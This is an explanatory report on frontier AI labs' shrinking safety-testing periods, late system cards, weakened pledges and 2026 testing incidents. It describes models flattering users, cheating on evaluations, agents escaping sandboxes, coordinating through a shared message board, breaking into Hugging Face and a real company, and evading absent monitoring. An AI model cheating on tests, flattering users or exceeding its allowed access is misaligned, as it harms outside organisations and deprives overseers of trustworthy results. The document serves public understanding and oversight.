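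The fallback plan was a good safeguard because a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to miss its date, so testers had less reason to fear finding one. Preparations such as rehearsing the tests could not help the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, because it had to wait for those results. The team warned the group that it would have little time to analyse them.

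Comparing six months with one week also exaggerates the change, because GPT-4's six months covered many kinds of testing and the corrections that followed, while GPT-4o's week covered only the preparedness evaluations. Even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass them.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers "just days" to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, a model OpenAI was about to release. The sources thought the company was hurrying to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the approach "reckless"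 and said this was the time to be more cautious.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also reports the sources' concern that OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its training is complete. A former technical staff member called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

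The second concern was fine-tuning. Testers can give a model extra training on specialised material, then retest how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. This is closer to what a determined attacker might do, but it takes expert help and custom data. OpenAI had promised such tests but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models.

Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating tests. OpenAI added that no agreed standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that talk of reduced testing was not "very fair".

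Automation is a good answer to the complaint about having only days to test, but not to the complaint about fine-tuning, because faster testing doesn't help if nobody runs the test. Testing a checkpoint can be sensible because it gives testers a head start, but it is safe only if the last rounds of training change little, which outsiders cannot check. METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, supported the general complaint under its own name. After o3's release, it wrote that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time.

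The two episodes, eleven months apart, are fairly good evidence that OpenAI kept testing periods short after promising more time. But the evidence comes from two newspaper stories that rely heavily on anonymous sources, and people who are satisfied with their employer's testing rarely contact reporters.

### Late and missing safety documents

Release dates and system cards are public, so outsiders can see when a document is late. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. Three releases in 2025 drew the most criticism.

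| Model | Release | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, longer report in late June | The model was still a preview, and the full report would follow general release |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card at release | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August | xAI did not answer *Fortune*'s questions |

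Google had signed several pledges to publish safety reports, including at the White House in 2023 and at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. It also claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", as quoted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), which made it hard to argue that the pledges did not apply. Google's defence was that it published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage, as *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) explains, but the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

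Sixty British lawmakers later signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google said it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had checked Gemini 2.5. If so, Google published the document late but did not skip the testing.

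OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 was that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, outperformed it on many benchmarks. This is a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk, since a weaker model adds little danger if the company has already tested a stronger one, but it was slightly premature because OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini two days after GPT-4.1. A weaker model can also be easier to misuse. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Both o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini did better on that test, although GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people.

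The xAI case was the most serious of the three, because Grok 4 was the company's most capable model and no document appeared for six weeks. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, a competitor, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked whether xAI had run its tests properly. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) also describes faults that appeared after the release. When asked for its opinion on a political question, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's first, which xAI corrected by changing the model's instructions. A system card published on time would probably not have mentioned this problem, since the company seems to have found it only after the launch.

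A late card is only weak evidence of time pressure. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told *Fortune* that companies which cannot keep such basic promises "are clearly releasing models too quickly". Haste could plausibly delay a card, because staff have to write it in the busiest week of the project, but writing up completed tests should take days, not months. A company may also prefer to say little when governments no longer press it, and the new Trump administration had signalled a much lighter approach to AI regulation.

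### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in some detail how the problem got past the company's checks.

OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers that score highly. This update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Although each change had looked beneficial on its own, OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

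The update did well on most of the tests before launch, and automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and researchers there were studying related problems.

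Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update when its measurements looked good. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The engineers who objected to launching *Challenger* were in a similar position, because they had observations about soot while the other side wanted numbers. But their warning was much more specific, because they named the part that would fail and the condition that would cause it, whereas OpenAI's testers had not identified sycophancy.

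The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

In its account of this episode, which many people cite as an example of rushing, OpenAI mentioned no deadline or rival. The company had no sycophancy test to cut, and it said it had expected the update to be fairly subtle. The episode does show that a late round of training can change a model's behaviour a good deal, which weakens OpenAI's defence of testing checkpoints. OpenAI also added safeguards afterwards, whereas one would expect a permanent rush to reduce them. It promised to include sycophancy in its launch tests and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the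 measurements looked good.

### Releases and outside tests in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, GPT-5.4 on 5 March according to its release notes, and then GPT-5.5, before starting a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. These four models came out over 141 days, an average of 47 days apart. If OpenAI still spent six months testing each model, it would have about four in testing at any time. This is possible with enough staff, but companies with several projects in progress are also the most vulnerable to firefighting.

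The whole industry was releasing models at a similar pace. NDTV, citing a count by the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*, reported that ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, and estimated that the large American developers launched or updated another ten to twelve. Together that is almost one a day, though many were variants of existing models, which would need less testing than new ones.

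It is hard to say how long any model stays in the lead, because the leader depends on the test. SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) compares models on ten published coding tests. Anthropic's models came first on seven, and SpaceXAI and OpenAI each led one and tied on another. SpaceXAI chose the tests, and some models are missing from some of them, but the results do not seem to show one clear leader. A lead can also be short. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the model's launch, and OpenAI released o3 on the day the card came out, so anyone who waited for the card before adopting Google's model already had a new rival to consider.

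The table shows what the public could learn about the testing of four releases in 2026.

| Release | Safety document | Testing described in public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | System card the same day | OpenAI's tests, which led it to treat the model as high-risk for cyberattacks |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update, 12 February | Google pointed to tests of an earlier model | Further tests that Google mentioned only when asked |
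| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | System card the same day | OpenAI's tests and an evaluation by METR |
| Grok 4.5, 8 July | Card dated 14 July | SpaceXAI's tests, mostly on the final version |

METR had fairly good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family. METR (2026) lists the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also answered questions about its own claims. The list does not include how many days the access lasted. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. This may be a reasonable condition for better access, but readers cannot tell whether the review removed anything.

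More time might not have solved another problem with the evaluation, which was that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating would have discarded data from some of the most informative tasks. An extra month might have helped METR design tasks that are harder to cheat on, but running the same tasks for longer would not have helped.

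The Deep Think case is closer to what happened at NASA, where reviewers compared new damage with earlier damage. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's model spends longer on each problem. The February update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, while Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had evaluated, had scored 31.1%. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. It first said that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had run more before the launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. A mode that thinks longer could also score higher without a new model, and Gallagher's employer, the Midas Project, campaigns for stricter oversight of AI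 companies. In either case, if users can do much more with a system than its testers could, the old results are a poor guide to its risks.

### What the law requires at release

Until 2026, American developers that published system cards did so mainly because they had promised to. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, state how far outside evaluators took part, and publish and follow a safety framework.

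The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter normally sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models before putting the model on the market. The report covers the tests and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The company also agrees to use independent evaluators in many cases and to allow adequate time for testing. Much of this information goes to the regulator but not to the public.

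SB 53 makes it harder to release a model before writing the report, but it sets no minimum testing time. A developer that tests for two days and describes the tests accurately could comply. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers far too small to deter a company valued at hundreds of billions.

The first dispute over California's new AI safety law arose within weeks, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the claim, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had put the model in its "High" category for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it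 had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) came out on time with details that the Midas Project could dispute, and a company that publishes fewer such details is harder to accuse.

SpaceXAI's record is mixed. In its framework, updated two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) states that it complies with the law. But the model card for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after the launch that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The law does not specifically require a model card, so the company could have published the necessary information elsewhere. It had also told users in the European Union to expect the model in mid-July, according to Quartz (2026), and may have prepared the card for that launch, though this is a guess. The six-day delay was still much shorter than the six weeks for Grok 4.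 SpaceXAI wrote in the card that the document's main purpose was to describe the model's capabilities.

### Did less time mean worse tests?

Developers have two good arguments for short testing periods. One is that computers can now do much of the work. Developers can run thousands of automated test questions on a model overnight and repeat them for every new version, while a group of experts might need weeks for the same job.

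Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers need two months on average to find a particular dangerous ability, with the same chance of finding it each day. They would have an 11% chance of finding it within a week, 37% within four weeks, and 95% within six months. If automation made them ten times as fast, their chance in one week would rise to 69%. To reach 95% in one week, they would have to work about 26 times as fast.

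Some kinds of testing hardly speed up. To find out whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, researchers have to wait for the beginners to do the work. Experts also need time to learn how a model behaves and think of new ways to attack it. And faster testing doesn't catch a fault that nobody has thought to test for, as happened with the sycophancy update.

The other argument is for releasing models step by step. OpenAI has long maintained that people learn about a technology's faults by using it, so it is better to release a series of slightly stronger models than to build in secret and release one very strong model. Early mistakes then happen while the stakes are low. Frequent releases can also make each step smaller. If capabilities grow at a steady rate, the steps between models are a third as large with six releases a year as with two. The company also has a recent, tested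 model to compare with each new one.

The sycophancy update partly supports this. Within two days, real use revealed a problem that weeks of internal work had missed, and OpenAI could restore the old version because it ran the model on its own computers. But the A/B test, the small first stage, did not catch the problem because its users liked the flattery. Restoring the old version also did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

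The argument for step-by-step release is weaker for dangerous capabilities. Fast release seems to be safe when failures show early, do limited damage and can be undone. A model that helps people make weapons does not meet these conditions, so a company cannot safely wait for the public to discover the fault. Step-by-step release also does not protect anyone from harm a model causes before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

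The argument for gradual release supports releasing models in small stages, which does not require short tests. At the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It planned to open the model to everyone within weeks. A stage like this can give testers more time if the company is willing to change its plans when they find a problem.

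The tests of o3 would probably have been better with more time. Testers said so, and fine-tuning was left out. But testing in 2026 was not necessarily worse than in 2023. Evaluators now have better tools, and METR could read the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) also reviews companies' own risk assessments, including one by Anthropic. However, the models can do far more than GPT-4 could, so testing could have improved and still have fallen behind their abilities.

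To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know how many days each test took, which version the testers used and which planned tests the company dropped, but a system card mostly describes the tests the company ran. Outsiders would also need a comparison, such as a longer test of the same model that found something the short one had missed. Even people inside a company may not have this information. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", which left staff unsure what the company had promised, whether it had kept its word and who was responsible.

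## Weakened pledges and the AI testing incidents of 2026

On 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI announced a new version of its safety framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. That July, both companies found that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Competition plainly influenced the two pledges, but its role in the testing failures is much harder to establish.

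### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would have to confirm first that the risks had really changed, acknowledge any adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The reasoning seems to be that once a dangerous ability is freely available, a second model with the same ability adds little danger. This is sometimes true. If anyone can get instructions for an attack from one company's model, blocking the same request in another model protects few people. The argument is weaker if the second model has many more users or is better at the task.

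Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 51% and still be more protective than the rival. The only other limit would be OpenAI's own assessment of the overall risk.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams keep cutting precautions because each can win by taking slightly fewer than the other. Two companies that both kept OpenAI's conditions could not undercut each other this way. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to reduce their precautions almost to its own level.

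Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company had promised to announce any use of the clause, and it did not mention using it in its accounts of the July incident.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

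Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. If the company could not do so in time, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

Anthropic dropped this promise from version 3 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the think tank GovAI, some of the old requirements, including a demanding RAND security standard, became recommendations to the industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

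In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) mostly explained why the old policy had become hard to apply. One difficulty was knowing when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were low-risk, though passing did not prove high risk either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

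Fast releases can weaken a safeguard even if nobody cuts it. If a trial takes six months and a new model appears every two months, the results describe a model that is three releases old.

Anthropic also wrote that governments had acted slowly and that politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had judged its own highest security level, meant to stop the world's most capable hacking organisations, to be "currently not possible".

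Anthropic was more direct about its rivals in a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, which cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI, Anthropic believes that falling behind would itself be bad for safety, presumably because less careful companies would then lead.

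The race models differ on how much one company can achieve by holding back, and even the more hopeful one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, requires a convincing commitment. A promise that a firm can rewrite is not very convincing, and Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Others expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, though "nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

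In place of the promise, Anthropic will publish safety goals, grade its own progress towards them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts will review these reports in some circumstances. The public will have more information than before, but a reviewer who finds a serious gap can only describe it, whereas anyone with a vote in the US Navy's submarine certification could delay the submarine.

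Anthropic's decision is the best-documented case of an AI lab removing a named safeguard and partly blaming competition. Unlike a company that skips an inspection, Anthropic gave up a promise about the future, before reaching the levels where that promise would have been hardest to keep. Nobody has traced any harm to the change.

### Eight weeks of missed warnings at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent (a model that uses tools and works on its own) has to exploit a known weakness in a program. Staff ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computer environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They also switched off the safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers, because they wanted to measure everything the models could do.

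No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. Some looked for ways to cheat, began leaving one another messages through a shared service, and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find material about the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board during the period it studied. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

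The most important missing safeguard was monitoring. OpenAI already had software that read its models' chains of thought and flagged dangerous plans. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight.

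Even without this monitoring, staff had several chances to stop the agents. The table follows OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and there was forbidden internet access | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July problems in a form that showed its importance |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
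| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the shared service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A second kind of alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test, and the next day they connected it to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI understood what had happened almost eight weeks after the first of these observations. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe.

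The agents worked much faster than the people supervising them, and a weekly review would have been far too slow to keep up. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of joint work by METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours.

The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise it existed. Similarly, engineers' objections to the *Challenger* launch never reached the top launch officials. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must hear about such behaviour and who can stop a test. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which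 NASA failed to do the night before the *Challenger* launch.

### Anthropic's tests and the open internet

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what went wrong.

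Anthropic had hired Irregular to provide some of its cybersecurity tests. The models had to break into fictional companies' computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four of the runs, a model called Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. It recognised signs that the target was real but carried on. In another run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

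The missing safeguards were simple. Nobody had properly checked that the test machines were offline, and nobody was watching the tests as they ran. The earliest incident was in April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

Occasional spot checks would probably not have helped, because reading 1,000 of the runs at random would have given only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. But a full search was feasible. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

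Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. That view is fair for most of what happened but fits Opus 4.7 less well. The company itself wrote that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour.

Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. In September Anthropic disclosed another case of unauthorised access, and a group of researchers said they had evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked a popular software service in May. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

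### Error or haste?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a schedule or a competitor as a reason for the missing safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that its controls had reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". Anthropic blamed the misunderstanding with Irregular, the unchecked internet access and the lack of live monitoring.

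Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied how the agents had behaved between 7 and 13 July. Their scope did not include OpenAI's investigation process or its plans for repairs, so their report could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face but not why nobody was watching them.

Error is a plausible explanation. OpenAI had never extended the monitoring to these tests, so it had not cut monitoring to save time. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so no launch date depended on it. Anthropic's search took only two days, so a general lack of time does not explain very well why it had not looked earlier.

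OpenAI's own rules may have added to the error. Under its 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level of danger needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A company that underestimates a model may therefore miss that its rules already require safeguards during development.

Some of OpenAI's decisions would also fit a company in a hurry. It resumed its cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service, and the agents were back on the internet the day after that. OpenAI does not explain why it restarted so soon. According to Constantin, the monitoring system that OpenAI introduced after the attack adds roughly 20% to the computing power a model needs. A company competing for computing power has a reason to leave such a system out of tests that look safe, though there is no record that anyone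 at OpenAI reasoned this way.

Companies' reports about themselves are weak evidence on this question. The *Columbia* investigators learned about schedule pressure because they asked workers as well as managers, and INSAG's first account of Chernobyl erred partly because it relied on what Soviet experts chose to disclose. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, with enough access to run the models and examine their training data. The researchers would also need to interview staff and see project plans to find out whether haste played a part.

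Speed could also have mattered because a safety margin depends on how capable the system is as well as on its safeguards. A sandbox that could contain the models of 2025 may not contain those of 2026, even if nobody has removed any checks. When a company's models improve every few months, it has to keep strengthening its safeguards to stay as safe as before. OpenAI acknowledged this when it wrote that it must keep its safeguards ahead of its models, "including pacing capabilities when needed". This differs from the O-ring case, in which NASA managers accepted worse and worse damage to the same seals.

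### What employees say

Several people inside the companies have spoken more openly about pace and money, and the best evidence comes from those who gave their names. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 because he feared that his employer and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, said he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival.

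All three statements appear in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, which the Hindustan Times reprinted. They are good evidence that some employees are seriously afraid of what the industry is building. But none describes a test or review that somebody skipped to save time, so they do little to explain why safeguards were missing that summer.

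The article describes the pressure more clearly. OpenAI set an internal model to work on a famous mathematics problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Anthropic filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI announced its own filing less than two weeks later. OpenAI staff let the agents' test continue that same month, but the timing alone cannot show that the share sale influenced their decision.

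Some sceptics told the newspaper that both companies had financial reasons to delay going public, since their computing costs were rising. If so, their leaders may have reasons besides safety to call for a slower pace. Others think the warnings exaggerate the danger and overlook benefits such as new drugs.

In October *Fortune* quoted two outside critics, GovAI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had just published a paper with co-authors including Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's view that labs often run new models internally before much safety testing and without the usual safeguards. Chan thought this was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but he did not name any incident or say that haste was the reason.

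On 24 November 2026 Axios reported mounting concern inside Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the article, some employees fear that executives will put profits before safety. This is the most direct claim about motive, but its sources are unnamed. Employees were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies and whether to continue training new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

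Two dozen sources are a lot for such an article, so the worry is probably real and fairly common. But they can't show how common it is among thousands of employees, and the worry is about what executives will do, rather than a report of what they have done. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back a release even to its own disadvantage, and added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The summer's incidents support that last point, since the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had been kept inside OpenAI's research environment until it broke out.

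## Pauses at AI labs and proposals for a common speed limit

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work several times in 2026, partly because of that summer's testing incidents. How strong this is as evidence against a permanent rush depends on how long the pauses lasted, what the labs did in the meantime, and whether outsiders could confirm them.

Most of the pauses affected training, which has several stages. The first is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. A later stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks in artificial environments and receives a score for each attempt.

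OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI's announcement of the September pause. The dates for Anthropic's Mythos model come from a post on X by Amodei, which Tech Trenches discusses in a critical blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*.

| When (2026) | What stopped | For how long | What continued | Who confirms it |
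|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | General release of Anthropic's Mythos | About four months | Sales of Anthropic's other models | Amodei |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra went to its first customers from 3 September | OpenAI |
| August | Anthropic's outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September | Anthropic |
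| September | OpenAI's other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | GPT-6.1 Sol came out within days | OpenAI |
| Late September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date; GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November | GPT-6.1 Sol | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, until January | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November | Anthropic, partly in its share prospectus |
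| November | General release of new frontier models by Anthropic | Until it can detect misuse better | Sales of existing models | Anthropic |

### What the pauses cost

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety test stopping a product. OpenAI abandoned the release after the model did worse in safety tests, according to Exame (2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol that week, pitching it as almost as good as the existing Astra at a much lower price, according to thezvi's *AI #188*. The company had prepared a similar fallback for GPT-4o in 2024.

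Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. He also called the six-week delay to pretraining substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

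The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security during the delay, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company seems to have had a large backlog of security work, as the firefighting model would predict for a company that is short of time. However, most of the issues may have been trivial, and better AI tools may have found faults that people would have missed a year earlier.

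Meanwhile the industry kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI released new versions of Astra and Sol, which thezvi had not yet had time to review fully in *AI #196*. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading.

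These launches suggest that the pauses cost the companies little revenue at the time, but do not show that the pauses were fake. A delay to pretraining takes months to affect what a company can sell, and the models on sale in November had finished pretraining well before then.

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, a year at the new rate would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a full year at the old rate.

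### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several leading labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

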